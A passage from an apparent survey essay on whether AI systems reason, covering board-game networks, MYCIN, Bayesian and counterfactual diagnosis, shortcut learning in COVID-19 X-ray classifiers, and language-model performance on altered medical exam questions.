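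Researchers often call such a representation a world model, an internal model of the process that produces the data. Here the network works out the board from many small rules, although the term suggests that it has also learned how the world works. One neuron responds when a disc has just been placed on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the player who moved. This is a good guess but can be wrong, because discs change colour only if they are trapped. The neuron doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

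Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how common rule-based neurons are. For each neuron, they fitted a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether a certain square is empty, to predict how active the neuron would be. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer, where neurons detect patterns that make a move legal.

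They then switched off the neurons for one pattern, such as a particular diagonal that makes a move to H3 legal. For squares outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell to under 1% of its former value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons evidently work as described, but the model can usually recognise the move in other ways. Other parts of the model seem to track changes of colour across the board in a way that a short list of questions can't capture.

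Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, but much of the computation that produces and uses it is tied to particular squares. A person who knows the rule about trapped lines can apply it from any square in any direction. The model approximates the rule with many heuristics, and the approximation is accurate because the board is small and the training data enormous. The Sokoban network looks more principled partly because its engineers made it use the same weights at every square, whereas Othello-GPT had to learn from move lists that squares have neighbours.

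### The four questions applied to game networks

In all three networks, intermediate states represent something about the game, and the output depends on them. When researchers changed the representation of a disc in Othello-GPT, a route in the Sokoban agent or a future move in Leela, the choice of move changed accordingly. This is more than Kornblith's account requires.

The three networks differ in how consistently they apply the same procedure regardless of content. The Sokoban agent uses the same weights to extend a route anywhere on the board. Leela reuses one head at several distances, but its methods vary with the pattern of captures and whether there is a checkmate. Othello-GPT's known rules are largely content-specific, since each applies only to certain squares.

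The evidence on unfamiliar inputs is mixed. Sokoban agents can form plans in levels with extra boxes, or with walls that appear and disappear. Taufeeque and colleagues got a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level, but they first had to make the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. The learned procedure was general enough for the larger board, but its original weights suited routes of the length seen in training.

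Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a chess network to imitate Stockfish, after removing from the training data all positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens. On such positions, 97.2% of the network's moves were legal. With as many as 15 white knights, 90.2% were still legal, but only 2.0% matched Stockfish's first choice. The network had learned how the pieces move well enough to apply the rules to unfamiliar positions, but its ability to judge good moves didn't carry over.

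The network also played Chess960, which has the normal rules but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. In a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960. On Lichess, however, its two ratings were almost the same, 1550 and 1571. Its opponents there included people, who also lose the benefit of memorised openings in Chess960. A smaller network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* had a larger gap, with ratings of 2054 at ordinary chess and 1539 at Chess960.

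No experiment has shown any of these networks treating a premise as support for a conclusion in Boghossian's sense. The mate on h4 makes Leela more likely to play the sacrifice on g6, as a reason should, but Boghossian requires a thinker who takes the mate to be a reason. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account also fits poorly, because a Sokoban plan is laid out like a map and has no obvious sentence-like parts. Buckner allows map-like representations and requires judgements that guide action. By his standard, the Sokoban agent is a strong candidate for practical inference, and so is Leela in the positions where its look-ahead determines the move.

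### Short look-ahead and general planning

A general planner should be able to look further ahead when a problem requires it. Leela's network runs once through a fixed number of layers, and its look-ahead fades by about the seventh move. The Sokoban agent can repeat its steps, and its plans improve when it has time to do so. This puts it closer to general planning, although its game is simpler.

Depth has to affect the choice, too. A system could represent a long line and still decide by how good the first move looks.

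*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports that language models playing a board game produce reasoning traces that look like tree search, but that the values of the first moves best explain what they play.

Researchers could test how far ahead a network looks by using pairs of positions that look alike and differ only in whether a line of moves works at its last move. A general planner should choose differently in the two positions however long the line is, as long as it has time to follow it. A network with short look-ahead should do so only when the line is short. Leela would probably behave like the short look-ahead network, since Cruz's probes read its future moves less accurately the further ahead they were. That evidence isn't conclusive, because a probe can miss information that the network stores in another form.

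Another way to test a system is to change the rules or the goal, as long as the system has some way of knowing the new goal. Mészáros and colleagues had their network play Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The network came last in its tournament, but nobody had told it about the new goal, and even an excellent planner would do badly if it were still trying to checkmate a king. Chess960 is a fairer test because it changes the familiar positions but keeps the goal. The network fell from third place to fifth in that variant, which suggests that it depends on familiar positions more than Stockfish's tree search does, although Mészáros and colleagues didn't check whether it looks ahead at all. Cruz suggests trying Leela on chess with slightly different rules, which would show whether the heads that carry information back from future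 moves still help when the moves have changed.

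## Diagnosis by rules, probabilities and causes

Many diagnostic programs can be understood without the probes and patching needed to find out whether a chess network looks ahead, because people wrote out the programs' steps and decided what each stored number stands for. Nobody disputes how such programs work, so any disagreement about whether they reason is about what counts as reasoning.

### MYCIN's rules

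Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating meningitis and other bacterial infections. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes the program as it stood in 1975, with 200 if-then rules that medical experts had helped to write. Each conclusion has a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Two of the rules, slightly reworded, are:

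- If the organism is gram-positive (the result of a staining test), is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.
- If the organism came from a throat culture and is a streptococcus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it doesn't belong to group D.

MYCIN works backwards from the question it has to answer. To determine whether an organism belongs to group D, it searches for rules that reach a conclusion about this and finds the throat rule. No rule establishes where the culture came from, so it prompts the physician for the site. If the culture did not come from the throat, MYCIN drops the rule and its remaining questions. Otherwise it prompts for the organism's identity, in case the laboratory has already identified it. If the physician types "unknown", MYCIN finds the streptococcus rule and prompts for the stain, shape and growth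 pattern.

Suppose the physician is certain of everything except the chains, and rates those 8 out of 10. MYCIN gives a set of conditions the certainty of the weakest one, 0.8 in this case, and multiplies it by the rule's own factor. The certainty that the organism is a streptococcus is therefore 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. This is the weakest condition in the throat rule, so the evidence against group D is 0.56 × 0.8, or about 0.45. MYCIN treats any condition at 0.2 or below as false.

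MYCIN checks the conditions of its rules against a list of facts, which is close to exact pattern matching. ELIZA also tries templates until one fits, but each match leads directly to a reply. MYCIN stores a rule's conclusion where other rules can use it, so two rules that experts wrote separately can together produce a result that neither contains.

### How MYCIN explained itself

Whenever MYCIN asked a question, the physician could type RULE to see an English translation of the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY gave a fuller explanation and let the physician follow the chain back. In the example, a physician who wondered why the growth pattern mattered would see the streptococcus rule, and could then trace it to the question about group D. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain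 its actions. They add that such a program need not be a psychological model of an expert.

MYCIN's explanations are accurate, because it prints the same rule that it runs, but they don't show why anyone should believe the rule. For example, one rule excludes five antibiotics, including clindamycin and vancomycin, if the patient has meningitis. The rule doesn't include the reason, which is probably that too little of these drugs reaches the fluid around the brain. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that rules of this kind condense an underlying model of the disease, and that only the model can justify them.

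### Bayes' theorem

Shortliffe offered certainty factors as an alternative to probabilities. Other diagnostic programs use probabilities directly and update them by Bayes' theorem. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. The probability that someone with a positive result has the disease is

$$P(D\mid +)=\frac{P(+\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(+\mid D)\,P(D)+P(+\mid \text{no }D)\,P(\text{no }D)}=\frac{0.9\times 0.01}{0.9\times 0.01+0.09\times 0.99}\approx 0.09$$

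Out of 1,000 people, ten have the disease, and nine of those ten test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 also test positive. So only nine of the 98 or so people with a positive result are ill.

In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the same positive result raises the probability of disease to about 53%. Each further piece of evidence updates the probability in the same way, starting from the previous result. In the original case, a second positive test would raise the probability from 9% to about 50%, if the two tests make their errors independently.

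### Networks of diseases and symptoms

Minsky's letter recogniser uses Bayes' theorem to choose one letter. A patient can have several diseases at once, so a diagnostic program needs a model that allows more than one answer. A Bayesian network has a node for each disease and symptom, and an arrow from each cause to its effects. *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020) traces such networks back to early systems such as Quick Medical Reference and Pathfinder. Newer networks often add a layer of risk factors, such as smoking, above the diseases.

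Many of these networks use a "noisy-OR" rule. Each disease that the patient has may or may not produce a given symptom, independently of the others, and one success is enough. The symptom is absent only if every possible cause fails:

$$P(\text{no symptom})=\lambda_0\prod_{i}\lambda_i$$

The product covers the diseases the patient has. Here $\lambda_i$ is the chance that disease *i* fails to produce the symptom, and $\lambda_0$ is the chance that nothing outside the model produces it. The rule keeps the network manageable because each arrow needs only one number.

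Suppose that asthma and acid reflux each affect 10% of a clinic's patients, independently of each other. Each disease causes a cough in 80% of the people who have it, and nothing else causes a cough. A patient with both diseases then has a cough with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%.

| What the program knows | Probability of asthma |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| The patient has a cough | 53% |
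| The patient has a cough and reflux | 12% |

Confirming reflux takes away most of the reason to suspect asthma, because reflux by itself would probably have caused the cough. Statisticians call this "explaining away". The network has no arrow between the two diseases. The lower probability of asthma follows from Bayes' theorem, so nobody had to write a rule that one disease counts against the other.

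In a program like MYCIN, a rule that infers asthma from a cough would give asthma the same support whether or not the patient had reflux, unless the rule included an exception for reflux. MYCIN lowers the support for rival hypotheses when only one can be true, as with the identity of an organism, but not for diagnoses, since a patient can have more than one. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, conclude that networks based on probability overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

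### Ranking diseases by what they explain

A network of this kind normally ranks diseases by how probable they are given everything known about the patient. But a disease can be probable without causing any of the patient's symptoms. Richens and colleagues, who worked at the British company Babylon Health, argue that this ranking is the wrong basis for diagnosis, which they define as finding the diseases most likely to be causing the symptoms, given the patient's medical history.

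One example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among people like him, but it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms. A good doctor would suggest a cause such as angina.

They therefore rank diseases by counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. One of their two measures, expected disablement, is the number of symptoms that should disappear if the disease were cured:

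$$\text{disablement}(D)=\sum_{s}P(s\text{ would be absent if }D\text{ were cured}\mid\text{evidence})$$

The sum covers every symptom *s* that the patient has. The program simulates a cure by switching the disease off in the model. The other measure, expected sufficiency, is the number of symptoms expected to remain if every other possible cause were switched off.

Invented numbers show how the rankings can differ. Suppose that 40% of smokers like this one have emphysema, which in this model never causes chest pain. Another 10% have angina, independently of emphysema, and it causes chest pain 80% of the time. Other causes produce chest pain in 20% of all such smokers. For a smoker with chest pain, the results are:

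| Disease | Probability | Expected sufficiency | Expected disablement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Angina | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The ordinary ranking puts emphysema first, and both counterfactual rankings put angina first. To calculate expected disablement for angina, the program does the following:

1. It uses the evidence to update the probability of each disease, and of the hidden factors that determine whether each cause takes effect in this patient.
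2. It switches angina off and leaves everything else as it was.
3. It works out whether the pain would still be there.

The figure falls from 0.32 to 0.30 because the patient may have angina that isn't causing the pain. It falls again to 0.24 because some other cause might keep the pain going after the angina is cured.

### The comparison with 44 doctors

Richens and colleagues tested the idea on 1,671 vignettes, short written cases in which the right diagnosis is known. One panel of doctors wrote and checked the cases without reference to the network. All the rankings used the same network, so any difference came from what each ranking used it to calculate.

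Another 44 doctors each diagnosed at least 50 of the cases. They could list as many diseases as they liked (2.58 on average), and the program had to give a list of the same length for the same case. A list counted as correct if it included the right disease. The doctors also saw written case notes that the program didn't get.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.40% |
| Ranking by probability | 72.52% |
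| Ranking by expected sufficiency | 77.26% |
| Ranking by expected disablement | 77.22% |

Expected sufficiency matched or beat 33 of the 44 doctors, compared with 23 for the ordinary ranking. It placed the right disease higher than the ordinary ranking did in 24.7% of the vignettes and lower in only 1.9%. For very rare diseases, it did better in 32.9% of cases. Most of the improvement was further down the list. Accuracy for the top-ranked disease rose by only 2.5%, while lists of more than five diseases had about 30% fewer misses.

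The design isolates the effect of the ranking well, but the experiment compared counterfactuals only with the plain probability, so it doesn't show that counterfactuals in particular caused the improvement. A simpler correction might produce much of the same improvement. In the smoker's case, chest pain triples the probability of angina and leaves that of emphysema unchanged, so a program that ranked diseases by how much the symptoms raised their probability would also put angina first.

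The vignettes may also favour the new ranking. A case writer starts from a disease and adds symptoms it causes, so the right answer always explains the symptoms, but real patients can have a disease that explains none of their complaints.

### Later work and tests

No outside group seems to have published an attempt to repeat the comparison. Richens, Lee and Johri declared no competing interests in the original article, but their *Author Correction* (2021) states that all three were employees of Babylon. They also made the code and data public.

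Richens, Lee and Johri (2019) point out in *Counterfactual diagnosis* that the network they studied wasn't the one Babylon used for patients, so tests of the company's app don't settle the matter. Those tests do show how much vignette results can vary. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* cites an earlier study in which the app ranked the right disease first in 21 of 30 cases. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers* used 400 different cases and found that a new rival, Avey, ranked the right disease first about 30 times as often as Babylon's app.

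Accuracy on vignettes may also be a poor guide to accuracy with real patients. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* reports that Ada, a widely used symptom checker, runs on a Bayesian network. Ada ranked the right disease first in 22 of the same 30 vignettes. *Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department* reports that, with emergency department patients, Ada's first suggestion was identical to the diagnosis in only 14% of cases. An identical match is a strict standard, though, and the first suggestion was identical or plausible in 58% of cases.

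*Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes the measures as variants of the "probability of necessity", the chance that an effect would have been absent without its cause, given that both occurred. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) explains that a causal network alone generally gives only a range for this probability. The smoker's 0.24 is a single number because the noisy-OR rule adds an assumption about how causes combine. Richens and colleagues accept that counterfactuals can't be derived from data without such assumptions.

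Their network also has no arrows between diseases, so if diabetes has damaged a patient's kidneys and the kidney disease causes swelling, the network can't trace the swelling back to the diabetes. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) argues that even a cause's total effect on an outcome isn't enough to identify the root cause, and *Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* (2023) proposes another counterfactual definition of root cause for individual patients. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) applies counterfactual reasoning to language models, which test a diagnosis by changing details of the case.

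Choosing a treatment may not require counterfactuals. A doctor who gives each patient whatever works best for similar patients will cure as many people as that information allows, without asking what caused a particular patient's pain. Counterfactuals matter more if the diagnosis is meant to explain that pain.

### Whether calculating with learned probabilities is pattern matching

Diagnostic networks whose numbers were fitted to many examples do statistical pattern matching. Richens and colleagues' network is a borderline case, because its numbers came from epidemiological data and doctors' estimates. But if fitted numbers ruled out reasoning, a doctor who learned from experience how common asthma is and then applied Bayes' theorem correctly wouldn't be reasoning either.

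The program uses the numbers in the same way wherever they come from. Replacing the figures for asthma with those for malaria would change the answers but not the calculation. In Shea's terms, the numbers are content-specific and the procedure is content-independent. The procedure is more than the uniform arithmetic of any neural network, because the quantities in it stand for diseases and symptoms.

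A Bayesian network can also be used to answer questions it wasn't built for. Richens and colleagues got a different ranking of diseases from the same numbers by asking what would happen if a disease were cured. A function fitted only to turn symptoms into diagnoses couldn't do this, because it has no separate record of what each disease causes.

Accuracy can't distinguish such a network from a much cruder program. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) simulated 1,000 cases from a noisy-OR network with 300 diseases and 1,000 findings. A program that only counted how many of the patient's findings each disease can cause ranked the correct disease first in 94.4% of cases. It ignores how common the diseases are, and it would give asthma the same score before and after someone confirmed reflux. Cases with a second possible explanation are therefore a better test of whether a program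 weighs causes against each other.

### How far these programs reason

MYCIN and the Bayesian networks easily meet Kornblith's requirement. Their intermediate states stand for organisms and diseases, and the output depends on those states. Anyone can confirm this by reading the code.

Each program also follows one procedure whatever the subject. MYCIN comes closer to a bare inferential transition than any of the search engines or game programs. It stores facts in three parts (an object, an attribute and a value), much as a sentence has parts, and it goes from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" for any rule on its list. The medical rules work as premises and the program that applies them as the rule of logic, so Carroll's regress does not arise. The certainty factors make the steps weaker than modus ponens, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's own account of uncertain reasoning attaches probabilities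 to sentence-like thoughts, and a Bayesian network does something similar with statements such as "the patient has asthma".

Both kinds of program can handle a combination of findings that nobody has recorded before, but neither can diagnose a disease that its builders left out. Shortliffe called it "a dubious assumption" that MYCIN's 65 types of clinical information covered everything relevant. By Pantsar's criterion, both kinds of program are robust only within the medicine that people have written into them.

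MYCIN also marks its premises as support, in words such as "strongly suggestive evidence", and draws the conclusion because a rule connects it to those premises. Boghossian still requires more than this, even apart from his view that nobody holds machines responsible for their reasoning. If a new form of vancomycin reached the brain easily, a physician who knew the reason for the meningitis rule would stop applying it to that drug, but MYCIN would keep excluding the drug until somebody edited the rule.

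## Diagnosis by trained networks

A network that learns to diagnose from scans or medical text gets its numbers from training, unlike MYCIN, and nobody knows in advance which features of a case will affect the diagnosis. These features may be signs of the disease or things that merely accompanied it in the training data.

### From pixels to a probability

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. A convolutional network, the usual program for classifying such images, moves small grids of weights called filters across the picture. At each position, it multiplies each brightness value by the corresponding weight and adds the products. For example, a three-by-three filter might have −1 in each cell of its left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right. It gives 0 on a patch of uniform brightness, but 3 × (9 − 2), or 21, on a patch with 2s in the left column and 9s in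 the right, so it detects vertical edges.

Later layers apply further filters to these results and can respond to larger structures, such as a rib or a hazy area in the lung. The last layer adds up the weighted features to give a score *z*, and the network turns the score into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score of 0 means a 50% probability of disease, and every additional 2.3 points multiplies the odds by about ten. Training raises the scores of images that people have labelled as diseased and lowers the others. Any feature that separates the two groups helps with this, whether or not it has a medical meaning, so a network can easily learn shortcuts.

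### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that recognised COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a similar network to find out what it learned. As in the earlier work, the training images with and without COVID-19 came from unconnected sources. All 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, while the 408 images with it came from scientific papers and websites. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

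They trained a second network on images from a single region of Spain, and tested each network on new images from its own collection and on images from the other. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a random image with the disease gets a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Both networks scored above 0.99 on their own collections, but on the unfamiliar images one fell to 0.76 and the other to 0.70, losing roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

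Simpler networks did no better on the unfamiliar images. Counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it didn't help either, so the drop wasn't just due to patients whose lungs looked normal. DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The researchers edited some images by hand to check that these features mattered.

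| Edit | Score before | Score after | Probability of COVID-19 before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image given the marker from a positive image | −13.86 | −0.01 | about 1 in a million | 50% |
| Positive image given the marker from a negative image | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders in a negative image moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | about 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

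In each test, at most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Putting the marker from the COVID-19 image on the negative image raised its predicted probability of COVID-19 from near zero to about 50%. After the opposite swap, the positive image's predicted probability was still 98.8%, so the network must have relied on other features too. These are individual images chosen to illustrate the problem, but the results are consistent with the network's poor performance on the other collection.

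A good result at a new hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray about as well on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that detects sex will have some success diagnosing the disease at both. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

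Much of the problem comes from how people collected the images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found such differences in the one that computer scientists had assembled, but not in the three that medical professionals had curated. The same training method might therefore learn real signs of disease from better data. A marker letter correlates with COVID-19 in only one collection of images, so much of what DeGrave and colleagues' networks learned fails Buckner's requirement that the features really correlate with the outcome.

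### The Swedish mammography trial

Networks that read mammograms have done much better in practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 105,934 Swedish women. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, software first estimated the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the scans rated as low or intermediate risk, and two read the high-risk scans. The radiologists could also see the software's findings. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software was a convolutional network.

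Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the group with AI support and 73.8% in the control group. The remaining cancers were found between screenings. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer correctly got a negative result. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

Crude shortcuts probably can't explain this result, because women with and without cancer went through the same screening programme, and differences in markers or image borders would have been little help in telling who was ill. However, the 80.5% figure is for radiologists and software working together. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* provides better evidence about software working alone, covering a different system and 115,973 cases from five screening services.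 The system detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, although it would have recalled more women for further tests (6.5% against 5.5%). Its performance held up at all five services.

These results count against the idea that statistical pattern matching must be superficial or fragile, but they don't show that the software reasons. A blood test can also detect disease reliably in many hospitals, and nobody thinks it infers anything. Accuracy on real patients shows that a network's features correlate with the disease, but the network could get from those features to its score by a single learned association. Even a radiologist may need little more than that to read a scan. Diagnosing from a patient's history usually requires combining findings that suggest different diagnoses, and people now use language models for that.

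### Exam questions without the right answer

Language models do very well on medical exams. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 14 models 1,273 questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. The two best models got 94.7% right, compared with 87.0% for human experts. But multiple-choice questions can contain clues to their answers. Gu (2025) gave models 175 questions that required a medical image, but left the image out. Most of the models still beat the 20% expected from guessing, apparently by using the wording, knowledge of which diseases are common, or memories of the questions.

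In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 exam questions and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the new versions and kept the 68 in which this was the correct choice. The medical problem was unchanged, so Bedi and colleagues expected a model that reasoned through it to do equally well on both versions.

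| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.88% | 42.65% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, trained to write reasoning traces. Llama-3.3-70B is not one, although Bedi and colleagues prompted all the models to work step by step. Llama's correct answers fell from 55 to 29, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 63 to 57.

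People might do worse on the altered questions too. Little (2023), in *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?*, reviews experiments in which students avoided "none of the above" when it was correct, even on questions they could have answered without any options. In Little's own experiments, the phrase made no significant difference when it was a wrong option, so the difficulty seems to arise when it is the correct answer, as in the questions Bedi and colleagues altered. Those questions may also demand a different judgement. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* points out that a student who chooses "none of the above" has to compare the listed options with every unlisted one. An exam question often asks for the best next step, and if the best one is missing, the second best may still look reasonable.

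No physicians took the altered test, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much the models relied on familiar answers. A model may have learned that "none of the above" is seldom right, which is a pattern in exams rather than in medicine, but students learn it too. The comparison between models is more informative because they were all tested in the same format, and the two reasoning models were much less affected than Llama.

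All three models are now out of date. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a harder version of the test in September 2026. They removed the answer options altogether, and another language model judged whether each free-text answer matched the official one. Across 12 models and 2,576 questions from three exams, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna did best without the options, at about 66%.

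Lucky guesses explain part of the drop in score. A model that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about 63% on the multiple-choice version. If it could also rule out two wrong options each time, it would score about 75%. Ruling out options is a legitimate form of reasoning, but open questions don't allow it. The judge may also have marked down some sensible answers because they differed from the official one. An independent expert agreed with 49 of its 50 verdicts, but an answer can differ from the official one and still be medically sound. Again, no physicians took the open version.

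### Memory of the exam questions

The questions in these exams are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for this by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, and the weakest model reconstructed 9.3%. The models may have inferred some questions from unusual options, but a detailed case is hard to guess.

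Familiarity seems to help. The models were 7.4 percentage points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct, and this gap grew to 14.5 points when they had no options to choose from. But familiarity can't explain most of their success, because for every model the largest group of questions, between 55.9% and 71.0% of the total, was those it answered correctly but couldn't reconstruct. When a provider's larger model correctly answered a question that its smaller model got wrong, the larger model was also less likely than usual to be able to reconstruct it.

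Training on a question can still improve a model's answer even if the model can't reproduce the question. Memory is also a matter of degree, since a model trained on hundreds of similar cases can draw on them without having been trained on the exact one, much as an experienced physician draws on past patients.

### Cases with misleading cues

A different kind of test uses new questions in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. Psychologists call this mistake the Einstellung effect, in which a habit that usually works keeps someone from seeing that it doesn't apply. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 such questions. In one, a patient born without a brain takes a drug that prevents blood clots, a detail that often leads to a question about bleeding in the brain. GPT-4o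 still considered a brain bleed possible. Another question involved a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, and OpenAI's o1 suggested measuring the pressure on the forehead, which isn't possible.

Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. The questions needed only basic medical knowledge, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the models' mistakes. But the physicians' score is also low for such basic questions. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians chose an answer that Kim and colleagues had marked as wrong.

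Kim and colleagues argue that these 20 questions weren't faulty, because DeepSeek-R1 usually gave the same answer each time, right or wrong, whereas a faulty question should make its answers vary. This is weak evidence, since a model can consistently give a sensible answer to a question whose official answer is mistaken. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on these questions, compared with 36% for the physicians. Misleading cues evidently affect people too, and not always on the same questions.

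*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test for newer models, with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The cases in a pair differ only in the findings that distinguish one disease from another. For example, a case of pneumonia might become a case of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, if a swollen leg after a long flight replaced the fever. A model that answers from the general impression of a case will give both cases the same diagnosis.

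| Model | First case correct | Both cases correct | Repeated the first diagnosis, among pairs with the first case correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.30% | 15.78% | 51.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.58% | 10.97% | 60.90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.09% | 12.36% | 42.98% |

When GPT-5 got the first case in a pair right, it got the second right only about 29% of the time. In more than a third of the errors that Chen and colleagues examined, its reasoning didn't account for the finding that should have changed the diagnosis. This looks like what critics mean when they say that a model only matches patterns, and it is better evidence than the altered exam questions because both cases in a pair have the same answer format.

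The test has weaknesses. Chen and colleagues chose first cases in which a rival disease was almost exactly as probable as the correct one, so even a perfect calculation of the odds might often have led to the rival diagnosis. A language model wrote the second cases. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1%, but they reviewed the cases without having to diagnose them, so nobody knows how often a physician would repeat the first diagnosis.

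The test also used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as two of the three judges that decided whether the second case pointed to the new disease. A pair needed two votes to be included, so at least one of these two models must have accepted the new diagnosis in every pair when it was proposed. Yet both models often failed to reach that diagnosis by themselves. They seem to be better at checking a diagnosis against the evidence than at thinking of it.

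Chen and colleagues used this to improve a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, without changing its weights. Their program makes the model list the findings before it settles on a diagnosis, look up evidence that separates the candidates, and penalise any disease whose expected signs are missing. These steps raised the share of pairs in which the model got both cases right from 11.86% to 19.94%, and to 24.21% when the program could also use what it had stored from training cases. As in the game programs, an explicit procedure improved the same network's decisions, though the model still misdiagnosed most of the second cases.

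### Comparisons with physicians on open cases

The altered questions were designed to expose weaknesses. On ordinary cases without answer options, language models often do better than physicians. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 74% with their usual resources and 76% with access to GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The scores reflected both the diagnosis and how well the response handled evidence for and against each diagnosis. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur et al., 2024) found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also outscored physicians on several sets of written cases. A later version of the study reported similar results with real emergency patients in Boston.

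Doctors can sometimes use this ability. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model, in difficult heart cases. Specialists who didn't know which assessments had involved AMIE preferred those by cardiologists who used it 46.7% of the time, and those by cardiologists alone 32.7% of the time.

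The models do less well at keeping several possible diagnoses open. *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (2 Minute Medicine, 2026) reports a study of models including Grok 4 and Claude 4.5 Opus. They did best at naming the final diagnosis and worst at listing the diagnoses worth considering, because they settled on a single answer too soon. A model that recognises the typical picture of a disease would show this pattern, but so would a physician who jumps to conclusions, which is a well-known cause of medical errors.

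A good written explanation may not settle whether a model reasoned. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared the quality of the diagnoses with that of the reasoning given for them in 3,033 model responses to real hospital cases. The two scores always differed by less than three points, and knowing one removed about 41% of the uncertainty about the other. The paper concludes that these results rule out superficial pattern matching.

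That conclusion doesn't follow, because a correct diagnosis is easier to justify than a wrong one. The scores would rise and fall together even if a model recognised the disease first and composed the reasons afterwards. Agha and colleagues, who plan to compare the written reasoning of six models with that of clinicians and students, are more careful to distinguish the quality of the writing from its faithfulness to what the model computed.

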